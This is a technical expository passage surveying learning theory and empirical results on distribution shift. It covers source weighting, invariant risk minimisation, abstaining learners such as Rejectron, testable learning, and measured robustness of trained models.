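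That lowest risk equals the average Bayes risk of the individual tasks if P_X determines the labelling rule. Otherwise it can be higher. In the earlier market with alternating softness readings, the target fruit could be all tasty or all bad with the same inputs, so any learner had a risk of at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Now suppose the fruit is bad in 90% of a population of such markets. With enough labelled training markets, the learner can discover this and always predict "bad", for an average risk of 10%. It will still be wrong about every fruit in the remaining markets, and it can't detect this from the unlabelled fruit. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work on such methods leaves open when they are effective and how to detect their failure.

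### Random shifts and the value of distant data

The random-shift model describes a population in which tasks are random perturbations of one distribution. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) divides the space of inputs and labels into K cells of equal target probability. To form each source distribution, it multiplies the probability of every cell by a random positive weight and rescales the total to 1. The density ratio between source and target is therefore random. Replication studies are a natural example, because teams that follow the same protocol still differ in many small, unintended ways.

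Both P(x) and P(y | x) change under this model, so the covariate shift assumption does not hold. With many cells and large samples, the average of any function of the data moves by a roughly normal amount, with variance s times the variance of the function. The strength s is the same for every function, so a learner can estimate it from the inputs alone and infer how far the labels have probably moved. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which cover settings where the labels can change in ways unrelated to the inputs.

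Jain, Bansak and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL Your Shift*, derive what happens when a learner pools n_T target examples with n_S source examples and predicts with averages inside fixed groups of inputs. The expected excess risk is proportional to

s·(n_S/(n_S + n_T))² + 1/(n_S + n_T).

The first term is the error caused by the shift, and the second is sampling error. With 100 target examples and s = 0.02, their sum is 0.0100 without any source data. Adding 33 source examples lowers it to about 0.0088, which is the minimum. Adding 100 instead brings it back to 0.0100, and with unlimited source data it rises to 0.0200. Training on any amount of data from this source alone is never better than training on 1/s = 50 target examples.

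Pooling does badly here because it gives every example the same weight. If the learner instead gives each dataset its best weight, the quantity becomes 1/(n_T + 1/(s + 1/n_S)), which falls steadily toward 1/150 ≈ 0.0067 as the source sample grows. More source data then never hurt, but each additional example helps less. *Data quality or data quantity?* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2025) defines a "data usefulness coefficient" as the share of excess risk that a new dataset removes when the weights are optimal. In this example, the coefficient is 1/3 for an unlimited source. In the paper's simulation, a buyer chooses between a cheap source whose distribution is far from the target's and a closer one that costs four times as much per example. The cheap source gives the lower error on a small budget because it supplies more examples, but its error levels off as the budget grows, and the closer source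 then does better.

Shifts in different sources can cancel when the sources are averaged. If N sources have independent shifts of strength s, averaging reduces the shift term to s/N, which matches the τ²/N in the earlier example. If the target is also a random perturbation, its own shift adds another s, just as a new task added τ². Correlated shifts cancel less well. If every pair of sources has a correlation of 0.5, the shift term never falls below s/2, however many sources there are.

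Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested weighting by source on census data. They predicted the logarithm of income in other states after training on data from California and a growing amount from Puerto Rico. Adding data from Puerto Rico first lowered the error for Texas and then raised it, whether the examples had equal weights or importance weights. For Washington, the error rose from the start. The error stayed low for both states when each source had a single weight, chosen so that the mixture matched the target state's shares of about 500 occupations. This is good evidence for weighting sources, but weaker evidence that the shifts are random, since wages and living costs in Puerto Rico differ systematically from those in most states.

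### What pooling cannot do without a ranking

If the shifts between sources follow no such pattern, a learner may be unable to find out which sources deserve weight. The no-free-lunch theorem of Hanneke and Kpotufe makes this precise for sources and a target that all share a best rule. It uses a number β for label noise, which runs from 0 in the noisiest problems to 1 in the least noisy. Suppose β is below 1, each source supplies fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, and there are enough sources. Then for any algorithm there is a collection of sources on which, with at least some fixed probability, its excess target risk is at least

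¼·n_T^(−1/(2−β)),

or 1/4 if there are no target examples. Up to a constant, this is what the n_T target examples would have achieved on their own, so the sources may add nothing however numerous they are. With β = 1/2 the theorem covers sources of one or two examples, and with β = 0.1 it covers sources of up to 18.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 informative sources each cast one vote for the right rule, while a million others vote almost at random. Among the random votes, the numbers for and against the rule typically differ by about √1,000,000 = 1,000, which is ten times the number of informative votes. Each source has too few examples for the learner to tell which kind it is.

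A learner can overcome this if it knows how the sources rank by transfer exponent, even with no other information about the distributions. It considers the most relevant dataset, then the two most relevant together, and so on, and keeps only the rules that do nearly as well on each pool as the best rule for that pool. It therefore considers about N pools instead of roughly 2^N combinations of datasets. The ranking can be approximate. When tasks drift slowly, the learner can sometimes rank datasets by date, because recent data are usually the most relevant. Pooling all the data can also work if a constant fraction of the examples comes from sources with low exponents.

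Baxter's theorem can guarantee gains from more tasks because it applies to a new task on average and allows for labelled examples from that task. The multitask theorem applies to one particular target, and its proof uses a case in which informative sources are as hard to identify as possible.

### A random new task and an arbitrary one

A low average risk over a population of tasks does not guarantee a low risk on any single task. If a rule's average risk is 5%, at most a tenth of the tasks can have a risk of 50% or more, so a task drawn at random has at most a 10% chance of being one of them. That limit may not hold if someone picks tasks because the rule does badly on them, or for a reason correlated with difficulty. Every task picked this way could be among that tenth. The risk can be even higher on a task from outside the population. In the example of task means, such a task's mean could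 be any number, so no value of τ² limits the error.

Invariant risk minimisation is an attempt to handle new tasks that are not random draws. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call the training tasks environments and look for features Φ(x) whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The method chooses Φ and a classifier w to

minimise R₁(w∘Φ) + … + R_N(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment at once.

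Suppose that the photographs of cats and dogs contain equal numbers of each animal, and that a feature based on the face indicates the right animal 75% of the time in both training environments. The location (indoors for cats, outdoors for dogs) indicates it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. ERM relies mainly on location. Invariant risk minimisation excludes location, because the best estimate of the probability of a cat given an indoor photograph is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. This exclusion requires a loss that scores probabilities. Under the 0–1 loss, "cat if indoors" is the best use of location in both environments, so the constraint would allow it. With only one training environment, the constraint has no effect and the method reduces to ERM.

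In a new environment where location is right only 10% of the time, the face rule is still 75% accurate. But if new environments are drawn at random from a population like the two training environments, location is right 85% of the time on average, so the method loses ten percentage points of accuracy by using the face rule. Whether the face rule is the better choice depends on whether the next environment is drawn at random from that population or could be any environment at all.

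The method also needs many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d others have a relation that changes between environments. The learner sees a linear mixture of all these features, with unlimited data from each environment. Barring coincidences, more than d environments are enough to force the method to ignore the changing features. With d or fewer environments whose average values for the changing features are linearly independent, some rule that uses those features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the invariant rule, so the method selects it over the invariant rule.

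For example, suppose there are two changing features and two training environments. The features average (1, 3) for cats in the first environment and (3, 1) in the second, with the signs reversed for dogs and the same spread everywhere. The sum of the two features averages 4 for cats and −4 for dogs in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a new environment where cats average (−2, −2), a rule based on the sum gets most animals wrong. With a third training environment, the sum would no longer look invariant unless the averages for cats also happened to add up to 4. With 100 changing features, the learner needs 101 environments.

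Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the mixture is nonlinear, a rule can come very close to satisfying the constraint and agree with the invariant rule on almost all the training data, yet behave like ERM's rule on a sufficiently different target. The method then fails on the kind of target Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for.

### Evidence that a future task comes from the same population

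The best evidence that training and test tasks come from the same population is that they were selected from it at random. If a health authority draws 40 hospitals by lot from a complete list and trains on their records, another hospital drawn from the list belongs to the same population by design. Future tasks rarely arise this way. For flow cytometry, Blanchard and colleagues rely on biological knowledge instead. Nearly every cell type of interest tends to be high or low on most measured attributes in all patients, so it is reasonable to treat patients as draws from one population.

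Test results can support the assumption if whole tasks are held out. A random split of the pooled examples puts the same tasks in both halves, so it doesn't measure error on new tasks. When whole tasks are held out, the earlier margin for held-out examples applies, but the sample size is the number of held-out tasks. At 95% confidence, 100 held-out tasks give a margin of about 14 percentage points, even if each has a million examples. Holding out the most recent tasks as well gives a check for drift, since without drift the error on them should be no higher than on tasks held out at random.

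Unlabelled inputs from the new task allow another check of whether it comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The check ranks tasks by how unusual their inputs are compared with those of the others, using a score chosen in advance. If the new task and the N earlier ones are drawn independently from one population, the new one has a chance of at most 1/(N + 1) of being the single most unusual. That outcome is significant at the 5% level with 19 earlier tasks but not with ten, so a small collection of tasks can hardly ever reveal an outsider. The check also misses tasks whose inputs look ordinary but whose labels follow a different rule.

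The random-shift model can also be checked against data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler compared gene activity in several tissues with that in the brain's cortex and found that the scaled differences in averages were close to normally distributed, as the model predicts. Zhang and Rothenhäusler cite a larger assessment by Jin and colleagues (2024), which covered 650 studies and 65 sites. These results support the model for these kinds of data. Jain and colleagues caution that their theory does not cover adversarial shifts.

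All of these checks use tasks that have already arrived, so they can't detect a later change in how tasks arise. If a laboratory replaces its flow cytometer, the measurements of every later patient may shift in the same direction. Records from a thousand earlier patients give a good estimate of how much patients differ, but they all come from one machine, so the sample size is one for predicting the effect of a new machine.

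## Learners that may abstain or reject a test distribution

The learners described so far must label every target input. A learner that may decline can have a guarantee under any shift in the inputs, as long as some rule in H labels both source and target correctly. For example, a learner trained on one flow cytometer could decline to label cells from a new machine when its training data don't show how to label them, or it could report that the new measurements as a whole differ too much from the old ones.

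### Abstaining on single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled examples from the source P and n unlabelled examples from the target Q, and one rule f in H labels both distributions perfectly. It returns a rule that may answer "tasty", answer "not tasty" or abstain. For any chosen ε and enough data, with high probability the rule must

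- answer wrongly on at most a share ε of target inputs, and
- abstain on at most a share ε of source inputs.

The second condition stops the learner from abstaining on everything. It applies to the source because no limit on target abstention is possible in general. For example, if all source fruit had the same softness, the learner might have no information about fruit of any other softness. However, the abstention rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

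The learner needs the unlabelled target data to decide where to abstain. Suppose H contains the rules that label fruit tasty on a single interval of softness, and no papaya in the source sample is tasty. A short interval of tasty fruit could still lie between any two neighbouring source readings, and every papaya in the target market could fall inside it. Without target data, the learner can be safe only by abstaining on every reading that is not in the source sample. If it has a target sample, it can abstain only in the gaps between source readings that hold more than k target papayas, and answer "not tasty" elsewhere. The tasty interval must fit inside one gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the target sample.

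The same reasoning applies to a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies and sends thousands of near copies. The copies look normal individually and are suspicious only because there are so many of them.

### Rejectron

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension.

1. Run ERM on the source sample to get a rule h.
2. Among rules in H that agree with h on every source example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most target examples that h still answers.
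3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target sample, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 runs ERM on an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each source example, labelled by h, and one copy of each target example still answered, with the opposite label to h. Because of the repetition, disagreeing with h on a single source example adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all of these target examples could remove.

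Suppose fruit is tasty when its softness is between 0.2 and 0.6, source softness is uniform from 0 to 0.5, and target softness is uniform from 0 to 1. ERM might return the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. The interval from 0.2 to 1 fits the source equally well but disagrees with ERM's interval on half the target fruit, so Rejectron abstains above 0.5. If fruit were tasty only between 0.2 and 0.4, the source would cover both ends of the interval. Every interval that fitted the source would then classify fruit above 0.5 as bad, and Rejectron would answer for nearly all the target fruit, even though half of it is softer than any source fruit. A variant called URejectron ignores the labels and would abstain above 0.5 in both cases.

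The error on the target sample is low because the true rule f is one of the candidates in step 2. Both f and h label every source example correctly, so they agree on the source sample. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, f would disagree with h on that same fraction, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron rarely abstains on the source distribution because it never abstains on an example in its source sample. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the region of abstention depends on about 1/ε rules from H. Because this region is simple and contains none of the n source examples, its source probability is at most of order d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of H. Setting this bound equal to ε gives a rate of √(d/n) for both conditions.

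The exact theorem limits target error to 2ε* and source abstention to ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals (d = 2) at 95% confidence, the limits are about 26% and 13% with 10,000 examples from each distribution, and about 3% and 1.5% with a million. Without shift, the error shrinks at the faster rate d/n when the class contains a perfect rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

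In an experiment on handwritten letters, a simplified URejectron trained one classifier to tell source images from target images and abstained on images that looked too much like target ones. The source had eight lower-case letters. Half of each target set was more of the same, and the other half was either capitals or thousands of near copies of letters that a letter classifier had misread. With a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both targets while rarely abstaining on the source. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from source data alone, had an error rate of 0.8% on the target with capitals and 77% on the one with copies. The 77% must refer to the copies alone, since the rest of that set was ordinary letters. The experiment was small, and each shift was easy to recognise.

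### The cost of computation

Rejectron's artificial dataset can have labels that no rule in H fits, and ERM on such data is generally intractable. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a reliable learner, which is a weaker tool than ERM, is enough. A reliable learner makes almost no false positives and, subject to that, misses as few positives as it can.

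Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a rule c on the source and then looks for regions that clearly belong to the target, searching separately among the inputs that c labels 1 and those it labels 0. An example with four points shows why it searches the two groups separately. Let H contain the linear rules through the origin, and let the source consist of the opposite points u and −u, while the target also contains v and −v. The source labels don't determine the label of v, so the learner must abstain on v and −v. But every rule in H puts opposite points on opposite sides, so none can separate one pair from the other. The points that c labels 1 include only one from each pair, and a rule in H can separate those two.

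Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning can therefore be much harder than ordinary learning. For example, rules of the form "tasty if soft and orange and heavy" are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient learner for any "or" of such rules, known as a DNF formula. Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

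### Rejecting the whole target sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire target sample. The learner must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

- If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.
- Whenever it accepts, its rule has a target risk of at most ε.

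If no rule in H is perfect on both distributions, the limit becomes Cλ + ε, where C is a constant and λ is the joint error. No learner can avoid the dependence on λ. The conditions place no restrictions on the target inputs, but the efficient algorithms need source inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

One algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k measurements. It rejects if any moment differs noticeably between source and target, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. The algorithm works for classes whose rules lie between two polynomials that are close together on the source, including linear rules and decision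 trees.

Another algorithm, for linear rules through the origin, estimates the true rule so precisely that the remaining candidate rules disagree only in a thin wedge. It accepts the target distribution if few target inputs fall in this wedge.

Even this weaker guarantee can require much more computation than ordinary learning. For convex sets in d dimensions with Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, while Klivans and colleagues prove that any testable learner needs time exponential in d.

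The definition also allows a learner to reject after the slightest shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that moment tests can reject a target whose total variation distance from the source is far below ε. If the labelling rule stays the same, such a shift cannot raise a fixed rule's error by ε or more, so the rejection is unnecessary. Their algorithms accept shifts up to a constant times ε. The paper also gives the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes, including linear rules with Gaussian source inputs.

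### Iterative Chow filtering

Requiring source and target moments to match is too strict for a learner that can abstain on individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source uniform on [−1, 1], a target uniform on [0, 1] and a rule that predicts 1 for positive inputs. The rule predicts 1 for half the source and all of the target. Removing a few inputs cannot make these proportions match, even though the source has plenty of data across the target's whole range.

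Their method requires only that target averages not exceed source averages by more than a factor R. It fits a rule f̂ to the source, then searches for a polynomial p whose average over the target inputs that f̂ labels 1 is far more than R times the average of |p| over the corresponding source inputs, counting all other inputs as zero in both averages. It does the same for inputs that f̂ labels 0. These averages generalise the Chow parameters of a rule, which give the method its name. If the search succeeds, there is a threshold for which the region where |p| exceeds it has at least R times as much target probability as source probability. The learner abstains on that region and searches again. Together, the removed regions contain at most all of the target probability, so they contain at most about 1/R of the source probability. Choosing R = 1/η keeps the rate of abstention on the source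 near η.

Where the learner still answers, a disagreement between f̂ and another rule in H can be at most about 1/η times as common on the target as on the source. (The proof uses polynomials just above and just below the other rule.) Take the other rule to be the one that achieves the joint error λ. On the source, the two rules disagree at most as often as one of them errs. The share of target inputs that f̂ answers wrongly is therefore at most about

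(λ + source error of f̂)/η.

If the numerator is 0.001 and η = 0.05, the bound is 0.02. Reducing η to 0.01 raises it to 0.10. With a numerator of 0.05, which would be good accuracy for many tasks, the bound at η = 0.05 is 1 and guarantees nothing. The full theorem gives a somewhat better bound because it divides only the source part of λ by η and adds the target part unchanged.

Setting η to the square root of the numerator makes both rates equal to that square root, which is about 3% for 0.001 and 22% for 0.05. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that if all we know is that some rule in H errs on at most 2% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that the target error and the source abstention rate are both below √(0.02/8) = 5%.

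The main advance of Chandrasekaran and colleagues is a faster algorithm. Earlier algorithms needed the squared gap between the upper and lower polynomials to be small on average, while theirs needs only the average gap to be small, which polynomials of much lower degree can achieve. For a DNF formula of size s with uniformly random binary inputs, the exponent in the running time falls from about √s to about (log s)². The algorithm still needs a source distribution on which rare, extreme values do not dominate the averages of polynomials.

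### Two models of equal difficulty, and label queries

A PQ learner can serve as a testable learner if it rejects the whole target sample whenever it would abstain on too much of that sample. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse, that a testable learner that works for every source distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time.

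The reduction turns a testable learner into one that may abstain. Suppose the testable learner accepts m source inputs but often rejects m target inputs. If we replace the source inputs with target inputs one at a time, some single replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 1/m of the total drop. We can therefore use the learner as a weak test that distinguishes a source input from a target input slightly better than chance. The reduction uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions, running the testable learner again in each one, until every region is one of three kinds. In regions where the testable learner accepts, the new learner uses its rule to answer. The new learner abstains in regions where nearly all the probability comes from the target. In regions where nearly all of it comes from the source, the new learner can give any answer, because few target inputs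 fall there.

Testable learning without assumptions on the source is therefore as hard as PQ learning. For linear rules, an efficient learner of this kind would also learn intersections of many linear rules efficiently, which nobody knows how to do even for two. The convenient source distributions were thus essential to the earlier algorithms.

Label queries avoid this obstacle for linear rules. Before seeing any target data, the learner may ask for the label of any point it chooses. In the method of Klivans and colleagues, it queries points in random directions, flips the sign of those labelled −1, and averages the results. The average is close to the vector w that defines the true rule. If the estimate is within γ/3 of w, the learner can safely answer for any input of length 1 whose inner product with the estimate is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value, because the error in the estimate is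 too small to change the sign. It then rescales the remaining source inputs so that a reasonable fraction of them also lie far from the boundary, and repeats.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any source and target, and with high probability every answer it gives is correct. But someone has to label the points it queries, which may lie far from any real input. For example, it may query a combination of measurements that no papaya could have.

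### What the guarantees leave open

A PQ learner may abstain on nearly all target data, or on all of it if the source and target share no inputs. The guarantee counts mistakes as a share of all target inputs, including those the learner declines to label, so a learner that abstains on 98% of target inputs and mislabels the other 2% still satisfies the error condition for ε = 0.02. Abstention may also affect some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people, and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

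The assumption about H matters as much as before. In the market where 1,000 source and 1,000 target softness readings alternate, all the source fruit is bad. Every cutoff rule that fits the source accepts at most one target reading, so for ε above 0.001 Rejectron finds no serious disagreement and answers for all the target fruit. If that fruit is tasty, nearly every answer is wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, because no cutoff rule classifies the fruit correctly in both source and target. If H contained every rule, Rejectron would abstain on all the target fruit.

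None of these methods can detect a change in the labelling rule. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but every label is reversed. A testable learner must then accept, and a PQ learner may abstain on only a share ε of the target. A rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input it answers. The bounds remain true only because λ is 1. A few labelled target inputs may be enough to reveal such a change. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 29 such inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

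## Measured performance of trained models under shift

The decomposition raises four questions that researchers can answer with labelled target data: whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy, whether models with equal source risk agree on the target, whether larger models do better, and whether any method beats ERM.

### Source accuracy as a predictor

A test set can differ from the source distribution even when it is carefully built to match it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. They drew images from the same sources, gave labellers the original instructions, and kept 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and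 by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Write T for the old test set and T′ for the new one. The increase in a rule's measured error has three parts:

R̂_T′(h) − R̂_T(h) = [R_P(h) − R̂_T(h)] + [R_Q(h) − R_P(h)] + [R̂_T′(h) − R_Q(h)].

The last bracket is chance error in the new sample. For 10,000 images it is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it cannot explain a drop of 11. The first bracket would be large if researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over a decade of use. In that case, later models should have lost part of their lead on the new images, but their lead grew. In percentages, the fitted lines were

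- new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10,
- new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet.

For a CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 93.5% on the old test set, the fitted line predicts an accuracy of 85.3% on the new test set, and the measured value was 85.2%. The ranking of models hardly changed, so Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to distribution shift. The new images were slightly harder, and keeping only the easiest candidate images recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

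In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar lines under other shifts, using more than 3,000 models that ranged from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. They rescaled each accuracy with the probit function, which converts a probability p into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so 95% becomes 1.64. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

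| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where the fit is close, changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moves it along the line, so models with lower source risk also have lower target risk. This was not true of the linear and cubic models in the x² problem. The earlier bounds only limit the difference between source and target risk, and do not predict that the difference will be both large and regular.

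A simple model shows how such a line can arise. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the d measurements are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ. On the target, the centre moves to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Take a linear rule that predicts the sign of θ·x, with θ of length 1. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and its target accuracy is

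Φ((α/γ)·(θ·μ/σ) + (β/(γσ))·(θ·Δ)).

When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero, of order 1/√d. On the probit scale, target accuracy is then α/γ times source accuracy. If α/γ = 0.7, source accuracies of 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of about 87.5% and 94.8%, regardless of how the rule was trained.

The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ. It fails if someone chooses the shift to hurt a particular model, or if pretraining data contain information about the shift. It also fails if the noise changes shape. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, noise that was equally strong in every direction gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

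Their clearest exception involves models trained to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested on images from another. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on images from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Nobody can tell from source data alone whether a new shift will follow a linear trend, because fitting the line requires target labels for at least some models. In more recent results for language models, the size of the drop also depends on the type of shift. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy on five tasks before and after changes to the prompts. Rephrasing the template lowered accuracy from 98% to 71% on one task and from 97% to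 92% on another. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, changing only the symbols for the answer options lowered it from 65% to 60%. These figures show that high source accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee a small drop. They don't contradict the linear trends, which compare models rather than tasks.

### Models that tie on the source

A line fitted to models of very different quality may be of little use for comparing models of equal quality. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many rules that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere.

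Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a mean ImageNet accuracy of 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. For 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. Within each group, a copy's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered images.

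These differences between retrained copies are compatible with the linear trends. The models in the rebuilt-ImageNet study had original accuracies from 21% to 83%, and a line over that range can fit very well even if models with the same original accuracy differ by a couple of percentage points on the new test set. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviations between copies were only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Variation between copies therefore explains almost none of ResNet-50's fall from 75.9% on ImageNet to 25.9% on ObjectNet.

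Models that differ only slightly in average accuracy can differ more in their behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. They compared the copies' calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual ones. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth type.

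The researchers also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. To test whether the models relied on gender stereotypes about professions, the researchers measured how much a pronoun's gender changed each model's probability of linking it to a given profession, then correlated this change with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model could therefore resolve pronouns accurately without relying heavily on the stereotypes, but one could not tell from the usual test score which models did so.

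Mismatch error can arise because the rule with the lowest source risk is the wrong one for the target. For example, a classifier of skin lesions may rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious ones, and every retrained copy would probably do the same. When the problem is instead underspecified, several rules tie for the lowest source risk, and which one the learner returns depends partly on the random seed. Retraining can then change how the model fails on the target, and whether the failure has become better or worse cannot be determined from source data.

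Disagreement between separately trained copies of a model might warn of errors when target labels are missing, because two models' average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. The results from D'Amour and colleagues show how loose this lower bound can be.

| Copies and test set | Average error | Pairs disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
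| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |

Disagreement ranks the four cases correctly but understates the error in each. *ODP-Bench* (2025) similarly finds that agreement between models ranks performance well on two shifted image datasets (rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979), even though the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy on these datasets.

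Agreement among models can also be badly misleading. In a small synthetic experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), several networks learned the function 1/r², where r is the input's distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the networks nearly agreed with one another and were all wrong. Each was built from units that extrapolate in a straight line, and the networks all extrapolated in the same direction. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry, which the function also has, remained accurate at new angles, with an error of about 0.05, but their error at new distances was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary networks.

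*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still calls it "highly challenging" to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. It states that methods that rely only on evidence from the model under test become less reliable under shift, and it adds evidence from a separate, broadly trained model. This can help if the second model makes different mistakes. Underspecification is harder to check in current language models, because pretraining one several times would take far more compute than pretraining BERT, which has 340 million parameters, five times.

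### Larger models and rare groups

Enlarging a network past the point where it fits every training example often lowers its average test error, as in double descent. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this enlargement can raise the error on rare groups even as average error falls. The error on a group is the target risk when the test distribution contains only that group.

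One experiment trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The other trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with most waterbirds pictured against water. Plain ERM did badly on the rarest groups at every model size. When the training examples were weighted so that every group counted equally, the smallest hair-colour network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had more than 60%. For birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted all the data did better than 42.4%.

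Weights on training examples lose their effect when a model fits every example. The training algorithm then determines which of the rules that fit the data the model learns, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that it tends to produce rules that require memorising fewer examples.

Their synthetic data has 3,000 training examples, each with a noisy core feature that reflects the true label and a much cleaner spurious feature that matches the label in 90% of cases. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the other 300 examples. A model that uses only the core feature would have to memorise about 480, because even the best rule based on that feature is wrong on about 16% of examples. Large models had a worst-group error of around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When the spurious feature matched the label only half the time, relying on it no longer reduced memorisation,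 and large models did better than all the small ones.

Balancing the groups by discarding most of the common examples also worked. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

BiT, a large pretrained model, had 52.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, twice that of ResNet-50, and 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. This seems to favor larger models, but BiT also had far more training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of data. It also measures average accuracy, which improved with size in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues too.

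Their explanation applies only to models that fit essentially all their training data. Large language models usually don't do this during pretraining, but they may when fine-tuned on a small dataset. The finding is therefore a reason to check performance on rare groups after fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut, but not a general reason to prefer small models.

### Methods designed for shift

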